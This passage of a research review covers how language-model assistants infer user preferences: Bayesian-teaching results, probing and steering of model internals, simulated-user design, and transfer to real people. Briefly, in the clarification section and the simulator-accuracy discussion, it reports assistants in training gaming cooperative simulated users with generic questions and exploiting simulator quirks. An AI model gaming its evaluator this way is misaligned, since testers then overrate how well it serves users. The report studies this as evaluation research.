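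The researchers trained models on two sets of conversations, both only about flights. In the first, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user then picked. In the second, which they call Bayesian teaching, the recommendations came from the ideal Bayesian assistant, so many of them were wrong, especially in early rounds. The researchers also tested the trained models on hotels and on real products from an online shop.

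| Test | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
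| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

In every comparison, the models learned more from training on guesses that were often wrong than from training on correct answers. After a single pick, the Gemma model trained on guesses matched the user 57% of the time, one point below the ideal assistant. After five picks it was five points below, so it was better at using one pick than at combining several.

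The likely reason is that the correct answer often can't be worked out from the conversation so far. Averaged over the five rounds, the ideal assistant is wrong about 40% of the time. In those cases, a model trained on correct answers learns to recommend a flight that the evidence counted against. Such examples should cancel out in a large enough dataset, because across many similar conversations the most common correct answer is the one the evidence favours. Training on the ideal assistant's guesses gives the model that answer every time, except in the first round, when there is no evidence to favour any flight. Adding data may not close the gap, though, since training on more examples produced no significant improvement.

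Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that wrong recommendations help only by stopping the model from memorising its training examples. To check this, they trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40% of them with random wrong flights. This version reached only 45%, and its results varied a lot between training runs. The ideal assistant's mistakes help because, unlike random ones, they are reasonable given the evidence.

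In the experiment with three priors, even training with the reversed prior produced most of the gain, so the other explanation, a lucky prior, cannot be the main cause.

A further experiment again separated inferring preferences from using them. The researchers trained Gemma only to state the preference vector that the ideal assistant considered most probable. Recommendations calculated from the vectors Gemma stated matched the user's choice 79% of the time, almost as often as the ideal assistant's. The recommendations Gemma made itself matched only 55% of the time. With training on both preferences and recommendations, the two figures were 79% and 78%.

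### How far the training carries over

The training conversations included all 624 preference vectors used in the flight test, so part of a trained model's score could come from having learned how preferences are distributed in this population. The other tests show how much of the improvement carries over to different tasks.

Choosing hotels is similar to choosing flights, and the ideal assistant again reaches 81%. Training on guesses raised Gemma's match rate by 39 points on flights and 29 on hotels, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. The share was about the same for Qwen and roughly two thirds for Llama. As the researchers increased the number of flight features from two to eight, the trained models fell only moderately further behind the ideal assistant.

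Web shopping differs more, because the assistant has to work from written product descriptions. Qiu and colleagues trained models directly on shopping conversations as a substitute for an ideal assistant, and these models reached 81% to 84%. Training on flights instead gave Gemma and Qwen about two thirds as much improvement, and Llama about half as much.

Before any training, Gemma and Llama improved by eight and nine points respectively over the five rounds of shopping, although they had learned almost nothing about flights. The descriptions of the products a shopper picks often state what the shopper wants. A language model may find it easier to notice that "machine washable" keeps coming up than to weigh a price against a duration. If so, the flight test understates how well small models learn preferences in general.

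On flights, Gemma trained on guesses improved with more informative option sets, but it levelled off while the ideal assistant was still getting better. Untrained Gemma did no better with informative option sets than with uninformative ones.

### What changes inside a trained model

A trained model could score well by tracking what the user probably wants, as the ideal assistant does, or by using a shortcut that produces similar recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the same three versions of Gemma to find out which. The version trained on the ideal assistant's guesses (guess-trained) agreed with the ideal assistant on 84% of final-round recommendations, and the version trained on correct answers (answer-trained) agreed on 69%.

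When the guess-trained Gemma chose a different flight from the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to the ideal assistant's last choice. The answer-trained Gemma gave them 48% and 26%. Both models disagreed with the ideal assistant more often when the ideal assistant was unsure, and this tendency was stronger in the guess-trained model.

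This Gemma model has 42 layers, and each turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the ideal assistant's beliefs about each of the user's four weights. Up to layer 15, the probes did no better than assuming that every weight was equally likely. Between layers 15 and 25 they became much more accurate, especially for the guess-trained model. They could predict almost nothing from untrained Gemma's activations, so the information came from the training, not from the probes' own calculations.

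A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's recommendations. For each feature, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant was most confident that the user liked high values, and did the same for low values. They then blended one of these averages into the activations for a new conversation, for example to make the model treat the user as someone who likes long flights. If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal assistant's would.

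The score averages the model's accuracy on those two kinds of cases, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 50%. The guess-trained Gemma got 77%. Blending in random numbers of the same overall size barely affected its recommendations, so the content of the change mattered. Most of the model's errors came from keeping its old recommendation, which it did more often when the change in belief was small.

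The answer-trained Gemma got 52%, hardly better than never changing. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it does not use the beliefs that the probes find in it. But they chose the layers and words to alter based on what worked on the guess-trained model, so a different choice might have had more effect. Even on the guess-trained model, the effect required changing eight layers and 33 consecutive pieces of text at once, and it disappeared in the upper layers, where the probes could still read the beliefs.

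Finally, the researchers calculated which flight the ideal assistant would recommend if it held the beliefs that the probes had read from each model. Comparing this with the model's own recommendation shows how much accuracy the model loses when it turns beliefs into a choice.

| Model | Training | Agreement with ideal assistant, calculated from probed beliefs | Gain over the model's own recommendations |
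|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Guesses | 86% | 2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 78% | 9 points |
| Llama 3 8B | Guesses | 86% | 3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 82% | 10 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Guesses | 80% | 7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 74% | 6 points |

Training on guesses seems to have given Gemma and Llama better beliefs and made them better at using those beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues say such a model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. That description doesn't fit Qwen, which had better beliefs after training on guesses but lost as much accuracy in using them as the version trained on correct answers. Altering Qwen's activations also had almost no effect on its recommendations.

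It is less clear how the models combine several picks. They could update a running belief after each pick, or review all the picks together when making a recommendation. The researchers blocked information flow inside the guess-trained Gemma so that it could use only one of these methods at a time. Agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only review the picks together, and to 56% when it could only keep a running belief. The model seems to rely more on reviewing the picks together, but neither method fully describes what it does, since both restrictions reduced agreement.

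### Newer models

All the models in the flight test date from 2024 or early 2025, and none had the special training in long reasoning that leads models to write thousands of words of working before they answer. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models with that training, and the closest evidence comes from a simpler task.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models on a game with four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who completed all their games averaged about 61%, and the best language models did about as well.

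This task has separate scores for choosing which buttons to press and for drawing the right conclusion from the colours. Only the second skill matters in the flight test, because the assistant does not choose which flights appear. Long reasoning also improved that skill more. Across eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, high effort cut losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and losses from badly chosen presses by 3.0.

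Long reasoning also helped the models benefit from extra evidence. With high reasoning effort, the estimated success rate was 40 points higher in games of 15 rounds than in games of two. The gain was about 11 points for models that wrote only a short chain of reasoning, and about three for models that had to answer at once. The last two groups resemble Gemma, which gained little from 30 rounds or from step-by-step prompting. The failure of step-by-step prompting in the flight test is therefore weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

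OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested both with and without extended reasoning. After 15 rounds without it, the button GPT-5 named had on average a 52% probability of being the biased one, given the colours it had seen. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%. Part of the increase came from GPT-5 choosing presses that gave it more useful evidence.

Other recent studies test something closer to learning preferences, but they leave out long reasoning or learning from choices alone. Arcanjo and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a newer Alibaba model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Using seven datasets, they showed it some of each person's choices and had it predict others. They compared it with a program that started from the model's first guess about each person and updated that guess by Bayes' rule. On four of the datasets, the model fell further behind the program as it saw more choices, by up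 to 17 percentage points. On the other three, it started lower and improved about as fast. The model was never significantly better than the program, so it was more useful as a source of first guesses than as a learner.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Jiang and Efroni, 2026) compared the beliefs of seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to those Bayes' rule prescribes as evidence arrives over several turns of conversation. Larger models accumulated evidence better and occasionally matched the correct posterior, which fits the pattern within the three model families in the flight test.

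In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash five earlier picks in an eight-feature version of the flight task. The models could also question the user before recommending a flight, with a penalty for each question, so the score doesn't isolate what they learned from the picks.

Newer models may also start from more realistic assumptions. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what various models would pay for hotel features from their choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human figure for the cancellation policy. As with the older models, such assumptions would mainly help with simulated users who resemble real people.

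None of these studies reports a match rate on Qiu and colleagues' flight test for a frontier model of late 2026, or for any model using extended reasoning. Such a model would probably score much higher than 51%, because five picks among three flights are few enough to work through in writing, and a model that can run code could write the ideal assistant as a short program. The low scores of older models should not be used to estimate how well it would do.

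### What a high score measures

When all 624 users are equally common, an assistant can reach 70% or 80% only by learning from the picks. The score does not show that it would learn from them without being told to. In the flight test, the user's opening message, which Tsvilodub and colleagues reproduce, says that the user has specific preferences that "remain the same" and that the assistant has to figure them out. People who book flights through an ordinary assistant rarely say this. To find out whether the assistant would still treat past bookings as evidence, testers would have to leave the explanation out.

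An assistant that wrote and ran its own Bayesian program would deserve its high score on flights, since recognising that such a program can solve the problem is a useful skill. The same approach would be much harder in the web-shopping test, where nobody can list everything a user might want, so a score from flights alone would overstate how well such an assistant learns preferences elsewhere.

A high match rate also does not mean that the assistant can tell the user what it has learned. Training on the ideal assistant's guesses raised Qwen 2.5 7B's match rate from 37% to 68%, but the match rate of recommendations calculated from its ratings of the user's preferences rose only from 34% to 36%, close to chance. A traveller who asked this model why it kept suggesting early flights would get an unreliable answer and would have trouble correcting its wrong inferences.

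## Users who answer questions in words

The users in the flight test express their preferences only by picking flights. A real traveller can also say what they want, and an assistant can ask. Testers who allow this can keep the preference vector as the answer key, but they need a second component that turns the weights into sentences.

A direct answer can reveal more than a pick. If the assistant asks how the user feels about price and the user truthfully names one of the five possible weights, about 125 of the 624 vectors remain. The expected information gain is 1.61 nats, compared with at most 1.10 for a pick among three flights. Four such questions identify the vector exactly, and an assistant that applied it correctly would match about 97% of the user's picks, compared with 81% for the ideal assistant after five picks. But the assistant would have had nothing to infer, because the user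 would have told it every weight. Testers therefore have to decide how freely the user answers and how much each question counts against the assistant.

### Requests written by people

In 2022, Lin and colleagues avoided building the second component by having people write the requests. In their game, FlightPref, a traveller with eight assigned preference weights played six rounds with an assistant. The traveller first described the flight they wanted from a set of three. In later rounds, the assistant could book straight away or ask for another description. Both players lost points for a wrong booking and earned more for a correct one made without asking, so travellers had a reason to explain their general tastes as well as point to a flight.

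A request such as "the JetBlue flight" is evidence in two ways. It identifies the flight the traveller wants now, whose features are informative in the same way as a pick. It also suggests that the airline matters to this traveller, who could have mentioned something else. Lin and colleagues combine the two in the likelihood of a request:

P(request | θ, options) = α × P(request, if the aim is to get the right flight) + (1 − α) × P(request, if the aim is to describe θ)

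Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, and the traveller is equally likely to be a JetBlue fan or someone who likes expensive flights. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify the flight equally well, so the first probability is 0.5 for both travellers. For the second probability, suppose a JetBlue fan would mention JetBlue 80% of the time and the other traveller 10%. With α at 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.65 and 0.30, and the probability of a JetBlue fan rises from 50% to 68%. Using only the first probability would have left it at 50%, and using only the second would have raised it to 89%.

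Lin and colleagues scored their program on 1,000 new sets of three flights. Its match rate was 59.1% when it used both kinds of evidence, 57.8% with descriptions alone and 52.8% with the requested flights alone. Descriptions helped most in early rounds, because people mentioned their strongest likes and dislikes. Later descriptions tended to repeat these, while each new flight still gave information about all eight features. The evaluation used the 91 highest-scoring of 813 games, so requests from a typical pair of players would probably have been less informative.

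What a traveller leaves out can also be evidence. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* assumes that any feature the user doesn't mention is irrelevant to the choice, and creates extra training comparisons by swapping the values of those features. This goes wrong if people mention only their strongest concerns. For example, a traveller with a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration might choose a flight at (0.4, 0.2) over one at (0.5, 0.8) and explain only that it is cheaper. Swapping the durations gives (0.4, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2). The program would record a preference for the first, but this traveller prefers the second, which scores −0.6 against −0.8 for the first.

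### A price on every question

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveWebPref, a test with a series of tasks such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings. Each simulated user has 27 attributes, such as a preferred seat or a hotel budget, and about half of them are unknown to the assistant at the start. An option that breaks a firm requirement has a utility of 0. Any other option has a utility of 0.2 + 0.8s, where s is a score from 0 to 1. When a task involves softer preferences, the option's general quality makes up 30% of s, and its fit with those preferences makes up the other 70%, with each preference weighted equally. Users therefore differ in what they like, but not in how much they care about each relevant preference.

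A program answers the assistant's questions. It responds only to questions about a single attribute and gives only the stored value. It does not answer sensitive questions, but the assistant is still penalized for asking them. The final score, net utility, is the total utility from ten tasks minus 0.5 times the penalty for asking and minus 0.25 times the penalty for the user's lost privacy.

| How the assistant decides what to ask | Questions | Utility from tasks | Net utility |
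|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Asks everything it is allowed to | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Asks what a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Asks if the current task justifies the cost | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Also counts the benefit to future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Knows the answers and the future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

A question that isn't worth asking for the current task alone can be worth asking once future tasks are counted. If asking lowers the score by 0.15 and the answer adds 0.05 each time the assistant uses it, the question produces a net gain by the fourth use. Over ten tasks, though, counting future tasks did only slightly better than judging by the current task, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The language model did worse than asking nothing,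 partly because it asked about all the decoy attributes, such as favourite colour, which never affect a task.

The low score for asking everything depends on the penalties assigned to questions. Those questions added 0.97 to the utility from tasks, but their penalties subtracted 2.35. If both penalties were about 60% lower, asking everything would beat asking nothing. The experiment shows how to weigh questions once the penalties are set, but it can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

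### Characters with a utility table

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, have a language model do the talking. The assistant helps to choose start times for ten San Francisco schools, with three possible times for each, which allows 59,049 schedules. The simulated user is a parent, principal or official with a hidden utility table. One parent at a preschool has this table:

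| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Own school starts at 7:50 | 0.252 |
| Own school starts at 8:40 | 0.126 |
| Start times change by less than 11.5 minutes on average across the district | 0.416 |
| Fewer than 2,500 students start at the same time | 0.332 |

No schedule satisfies all of this parent's preferences. The best possible total is 0.748, the sum of the last two rows, so the best schedule for this parent has the preschool opening at 9:30, even though the parent wants an early start. An assistant that only follows the parent's first request will not find this schedule.

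The language model is given the table and instructed not to reveal it. A separate tool calculates the utility of each proposed schedule. For half the characters, the tool reports only whether the schedule is the best possible. For the others, it also reports the utility and which goals the schedule meets. The assistant's score is the utility of the best schedule found during the conversation, divided by the highest possible utility. Combining 109 utility tables with two kinds of feedback and two speaking styles gives 436 characters.

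The most carefully designed assistant found a best possible schedule for 17% of characters after one exchange and 65% after a full conversation. When Drossman and colleagues told the characters to share everything in their first message, success after one exchange rose only to 26%. In full conversations, success was 44% with vague speakers who had yes-or-no feedback and 76% with precise speakers who had detailed feedback, although both groups had the same utility tables. The score therefore depends partly on how the user talks. It does not penalize extra turns, but the researchers report conversation length separately.

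### When guessing beats asking

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, reduce the decision to a small mathematical model. A user is a list of n yes-or-no preferences. There are two types of user, one starting with "no" to everything and the other with "yes" to everything, and each preference then flips with probability p. The assistant knows how common the types are. It asks about k preferences, gets correct answers, guesses the rest and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

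n − k − B

The user thus gains one point for each preference the assistant guesses correctly and nothing for each one it asks about. An assistant that asks about all n preferences serves the user perfectly but earns a utility of 0.

The best number of questions depends on the population. With p at 10%, the expected utilities are:

| Population | No questions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
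| 10 preferences, types equally common | 5.00 | **7.38** | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| 10 preferences, 90% of one type | **8.20** | 7.38 | 7.02 | 6.14 |
| 30 preferences, 80% of one type | 22.20 | 23.78 | **24.17** | 23.70 |

When the types are equally common, a second question doesn't improve the assistant's guess. If its answer agrees with the first, the assistant keeps its guess, and if it disagrees, the two types are equally likely again. When 90% of users are of one type, the assistant does best on average by assuming that every user is of that type. Users of the common type then get an average of 9 points out of 10, and the others get 1. Park and colleagues show that a planner who gives more weight to badly served users sometimes prefers to ask more questions.

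They also tried the approach on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as "yes" and the rest as "no". With a penalty of 0.3 points per question instead of 1, average utility was highest after four questions. With a strong enough aversion to inequality, it was best to ask about all ten. Asking about all ten scores 10 − 3 = 7 points with the smaller penalty, but zero in the basic model, because each question there loses as many points as a correct guess earns.

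### Leaks, inventions and overly helpful answers

The simulated users in Park and colleagues' model and in ActiveWebPref's main experiments can't misstate their preferences, because a program supplies every answer. A language model playing the user can make several kinds of mistakes.

A simulated user who answers in words can reveal the preferences the assistant is supposed to learn. Drossman and colleagues warn that a model with the utility function in its prompt may be "leaking" it in conversation. A user who says that price matters twice as much as duration has told the assistant much of what it was meant to work out. The opening request can also reveal too much, so *MemAudit* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, uses tasks designed to keep the user's hidden traits out of that request. In tests of conversational recommenders, the simulated user may have access to the item the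 assistant is supposed to find. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) lists this as a known problem, along with users who accept recommendations too readily.

A model can also invent preferences. Suppose the preference vector has no weight for the airline, but when the assistant asks, the user claims to like Delta. If the assistant then books a Delta flight with a price of 0.4 instead of an otherwise identical flight at 0.2, a user with a weight of −1 on price loses 0.2 in utility, and the assistant loses points for believing the user. The simulator in *ToolTurns* (2026) is strictly forbidden to attribute made-up facts to the assistant, but it may introduce preferences of its own. Invented preferences help keep a dialogue going, but an answer key made of weights would not include them. Telling the model to stay within a character's knowledge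 may not be enough. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found signs that the model's own knowledge affected product ratings by characters who were supposed to lack it, even when the prompt told the model to ignore it.

A third fault is answering too helpfully. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the assistant asked a question such as "Is there anything to add?" The assistant in training soon learned to ask almost nothing but such questions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training and kept the original one for testing.

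A simulated user told to give one detail at a time may still give several. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited 667 answers to each of two assistants. The simulated user gave two or more hidden details in 31% of its answers to one assistant and 20% to the other. It rarely volunteered details on unrelated topics, so most of these answers came from broad questions.

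### Can a language model make up the weights?

A tester could describe a traveller in a few sentences instead of using a preference vector, and let a language model decide how much each feature matters as questions arise. The model's answers could still serve as an answer key if they all followed from one utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, August 2026) tested whether they do.

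Researchers gave six models short descriptions of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each model the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $280, X leaves the traveller $50 better off and Y only $20, so Y should have to become $30 cheaper to match X. If the model answers that Y would have to become $80 cheaper, no single utility function fits all its answers.

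Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers and looked for the set of dollar values that fitted them best. Each item could take any value, so a weighted sum of features was only one of the possibilities. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the model's nine groups of questions, even allowing for chance. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups.

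The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model. Asking more often wouldn't remove these contradictions, since they remain after averaging.

The models answered each question in a fresh prompt, without their earlier answers, so they might be more consistent within one conversation. The study also has no human comparison, and people contradict themselves on such questions too. But a simulated user's preferences have to be consistent to serve as an answer key. If they depend on how the assistant words its question, the same recommendation can be right after one question and wrong after another. Testers who want exact scores therefore need to fix the weights first and prevent the language model from making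 up others.

### Keeping the answers true to the weights

The strictest solution is a table of fixed replies. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, stores pairs of topics and answers. A question about order, for example, gets the reply "Sort it descending." In FlightPref, 40 sentences would cover eight features with five possible weights each. Every assistant would get the same answers, and testers could still calculate the ideal Bayesian assistant exactly. But a table can't answer questions it doesn't cover, such as whether saving $50 is worth an extra stop, even though the weights determine the answer. It also tests little understanding of language, because it repeats the same sentences.

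An assistant may ask about a feature that isn't in the simulated user's table of preferences. The user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) calls such questions irrelevant, and the one in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) says "I don't know". Both replies keep the user from inventing preferences, but in a test built on weights they could show the assistant which features are on the hidden list. "I don't mind" would be better there, because it is true of any feature that doesn't affect utility, and a user would say the same about a listed feature with a weight of zero.

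Conversation can be more natural if a program chooses what to reveal and a language model only puts it into words. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) sets out rules for choosing what to reveal. The user reveals only the item that precisely matches the question, reveals it once, and otherwise deflects without giving hints. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of financial assistants, similarly separates the user's character and wants from the rules for revealing them. When the assistant's work departs from the hidden investment strategy, the user names the part that is wrong but doesn't restate the strategy.

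These rules protect the weights best if the language model is never given the full list. For a question about duration, the program could pass on only "mildly prefers shorter flights", so the model could not leak the weight on price. Testers could still calculate what an ideal assistant would do with the facts the program released, assuming the wording is perfectly clear. If the model has the full list, as in *AcCoRD*, a second model can check each reply against the instructions. *AcCoRD* allows up to five attempts to produce an acceptable reply.

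Neither method stops an assistant from asking about every feature in turn. A cap on questions does, and *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses one for the assistant's initial interview. But a cap gives the assistant no reason to stop before reaching it. A penalty for each question does, though it requires an assumption about how much questions bother people. Neither a cap nor a per-question penalty prevents broad questions that draw out several facts at once, so it would be better to penalize the assistant for each fact the user reveals.

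Testers can also make the answers less perfect. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has six kinds of user: precise, vague, off-topic, self-contradictory, factually wrong and unwilling to answer. If these users answered from a preference vector, testers could set the rate of wrong answers exactly, as they do for wrong picks, and include that rate in the ideal assistant's likelihood.

Testers need to check what the simulated user said, whatever the simulator's design. *MultiVerse* (2026) cites an audit that found simulator errors in 40% to 47% of conversations in an older test, and in 16% in a newer setting that constrained the user more. *MultiVerse* limits the user to answering questions about a short list of hidden items. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) combines prompt rules with automatic checks and rewrites, and a later audit of about 49,000 sentences found no leaks. A language model did most of the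 reading, and the researchers reviewed about 300 sentences, including every one the model had flagged. *LexPilot* (2026) checks for invented answers by removing a fact from the simulated user's information, asking about it and seeing whether the user admits not knowing.

Another useful check is to replace the language model that voices the user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an assistant's scores had a standard deviation of only about two points when different models voiced the user. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model also made little difference, but with a 3-billion-parameter one, the quality of the assistant's answers after a clarifying question fell from 0.77 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant was learning from the user's replies, and the smallest model often failed to express what the user wanted.

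## Whether results carry over to real people

Suppose assistant A has a higher match rate than assistant B on users defined by preference vectors. The argument that A will also serve real people better has several steps:

1. A beats B on the simulated users.
2. The features in the test are the ones that real people care about.
3. Real people's preferences are distributed roughly as they are in the simulated population.
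4. Real people choose roughly by the assumed rule, making mistakes of the assumed kind.
5. An assistant that more often recommends what a person would pick serves that person better.
6. Therefore, A will serve real people better than B.

The test shows only that A beats B on the simulated users. The other assumptions needn't be exactly true, but the conclusion fails if they are wrong in a way that favours B. For example, suppose A matches every user 60% of the time, while B always recommends something cheap and matches bargain hunters 75% of the time and everyone else 30%. If 40% of users are bargain hunters, as in the uniform flight population, B's overall match rate is 48%, which is lower than A's. If 80% are bargain hunters, B's rate is 66%, which is higher than A's.

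### Ranking, scores, individuals and training

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose assistants A and B match real people's picks 60% and 50% of the time. If they score 80% and 70% in the simulator, it ranks them correctly but overstates how good they are. If they score 60% and 50%, the simulator also gets the absolute scores right, but it may still predict a particular person's choices poorly, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average.

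A simulator that ranks existing assistants correctly may still be bad for training. An assistant trained on simulated users learns whatever raises its score with them, which can include exploiting their quirks.

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what the tester wants to know. A simulator that only ranks two assistants correctly is good enough for choosing between them, but a tester who wants to tell customers that an assistant is right 80% of the time needs the score itself to be accurate.

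### Five hundred people as users

Qiu and colleagues put 500 people in the simulated user's place. Each person rated their own preferences on the four flight features, which gave the researchers a preference vector for that person, and then made five picks. The researchers told participants to choose consistently with their ratings and made them think for at least 30 seconds before each pick.

The picks agreed with the ratings only 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For about 40% of participants, the picks and ratings agreed in at least four of the five rounds. If everyone had the same 60% chance of agreement in every round, that figure would be about 34%. The preference vectors therefore seem to describe some people better than others, although some participants may have had easier sets.

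Every assistant had a lower match rate with these people than the best assistants had with simulated users, and the ideal Bayesian assistant's score fell too. The absolute scores from the main test therefore don't carry over.

The ranking of methods partly carried over to real people. In all three model families, training on the ideal assistant's guesses still worked better than training on correct answers, and both kinds of trained model improved as they saw more picks. But the untrained models, which had been close to chance with simulated users, did well with real people after a single pick and then stopped improving. The guess-trained models clearly beat them in only some of the families. Guess-trained models also did better than the ideal assistant, which had ranked first with simulated users.

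The untrained models did well mainly because people's preferences were easy to guess. Most participants wanted cheap flights, for instance. This fits the earlier result that untrained Gemma's match rate rose to about 60% when simulated users had the participants' stated preferences. Those simulated users never made mistakes, so the whole increase came from the change in preferences.

The ideal assistant probably lost its lead because it started with no expectation that people prefer low prices and because, as in the noise experiment, it assumed that users never err. Since participants' picks fit their ratings only 60% of the time, it would have ruled out most participants' stated vectors before its last recommendation. Testers could correct both assumptions by basing the prior on people's ratings and allowing for errors.

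In another version, the assistants again learned from people's actual picks, but the researchers scored them against the flights each person's ratings favoured in 100 new sets. Guess-trained Gemma did best. Untrained Gemma started ahead of the others but got worse as it saw more picks. People's picks therefore contained useful information about their stated preferences, despite the disagreement between the two, and the trained model could use it.

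### What explains the other 40%

Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to people's inconsistency, which they say made the choices "impossible to predict with high accuracy". But a person's choice may disagree with their ratings because they chose carelessly, because the ratings described their preferences badly, or because no weighted sum can describe those preferences. Missing features, such as the airline, can't be the cause, because participants saw only the four features they had rated.

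The ratings were coarse, and participants gave them before seeing any flights. Someone who strongly prefers both cheap and short flights gets a weight of −1 on each, even if price matters about three times as much to them. Suppose this person's real weights are −1 on price and −0.3 on duration, and they face these two flights:

| Flight | Price | Duration | Utility from ratings | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
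| Cheap and slow | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.90 | −0.41 |
| Dearer and fast | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.80 | −0.59 |

The person takes the cheap flight, which is right for them, and the researchers count it as inconsistent. Assuming feature values are normally distributed, a rough calculation suggests that this person's choices would match their own ratings on only about 77% of sets of three flights, even though they never made a mistake. By the same calculation, the choices of someone who never made a mistake would match 60% of the time if the ratings explained about 40% of the variance in how much they liked the flights. So we can't tell from the 60% figure alone whether people chose inconsistently or the ratings captured their preferences poorly.

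Untrained Gemma's results suggest that real people differ from the simulated users by more than random lapses. Gemma matched real people's choices about 60% of the time, roughly as often as it matched faultless simulated users with those people's stated weights. If real people were the same users with random lapses added, the match rate should have been lower. Gemma would recommend the flight that the stated weights favoured 60% of the time, and the person would pick that flight 60% of the time, so both would happen in 36% of cases. If lapses fell evenly on the other two flights, Gemma would match another 8% of picks by chance, for a total of 44%. Even if every lapse and every wrong recommendation fell on the same second-best flight, the total would be only 52%.

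Gemma may have guessed better than this for real people, since many of them shared the most common preferences. But under either assumption about lapses, it would have had to agree with the ratings every time to reach 60%. More likely, many of the supposed mistakes were choices of flights with broad appeal, which Gemma tended to recommend and the ratings undervalued. This suggests that the questionnaire or the weighted sum caused some of the disagreement, though the evidence is tentative because the figures are rounded.

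Testers could separate the causes better by showing people some option sets twice. A person who picks a different flight the second time is either erring or nearly indifferent. If people repeat their picks but still contradict their ratings, the ratings or the utility formula must be wrong. The repeated picks would also give testers a realistic error rate for both the simulated user and the ideal assistant.

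### Scripted teachers and human teachers

Research on robot learning had already shown how a simulator can favour programs that share its assumptions. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared human teachers with an error-free scripted teacher like the one in *B-Pref*. The scripted teacher picks whichever clip of a robot has the higher total reward, counting every moment equally.

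The standard learning program assumed that teachers judge clips in this way. A newer program allowed for teachers whose judgments depend on what happened earlier in the clip and give some moments more weight than others. In maze tasks with human teachers, robots trained with the standard program averaged 20 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Robots trained with the newer program averaged 49, and those given the true reward averaged 59. On several tasks, including some easy walking tasks, the standard program did better with scripted teachers than with human ones, while the newer program did well with both.

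The human and scripted teachers often disagreed, but carelessness was probably not the main reason, because the human teachers were the researchers. In one example, a person noticed that the robot was heading in the right direction, which the scripted teacher's formula missed. Kim and colleagues warn that tests with scripted teachers "can generate misleading information". The same problem could arise when comparing a flight recommendation assistant built around a weighted sum with one that can learn other kinds of preference. The weighted-sum assistant has an advantage with simulated users who follow a weighted sum, but may not have it with real people.

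### Language models in the place of people

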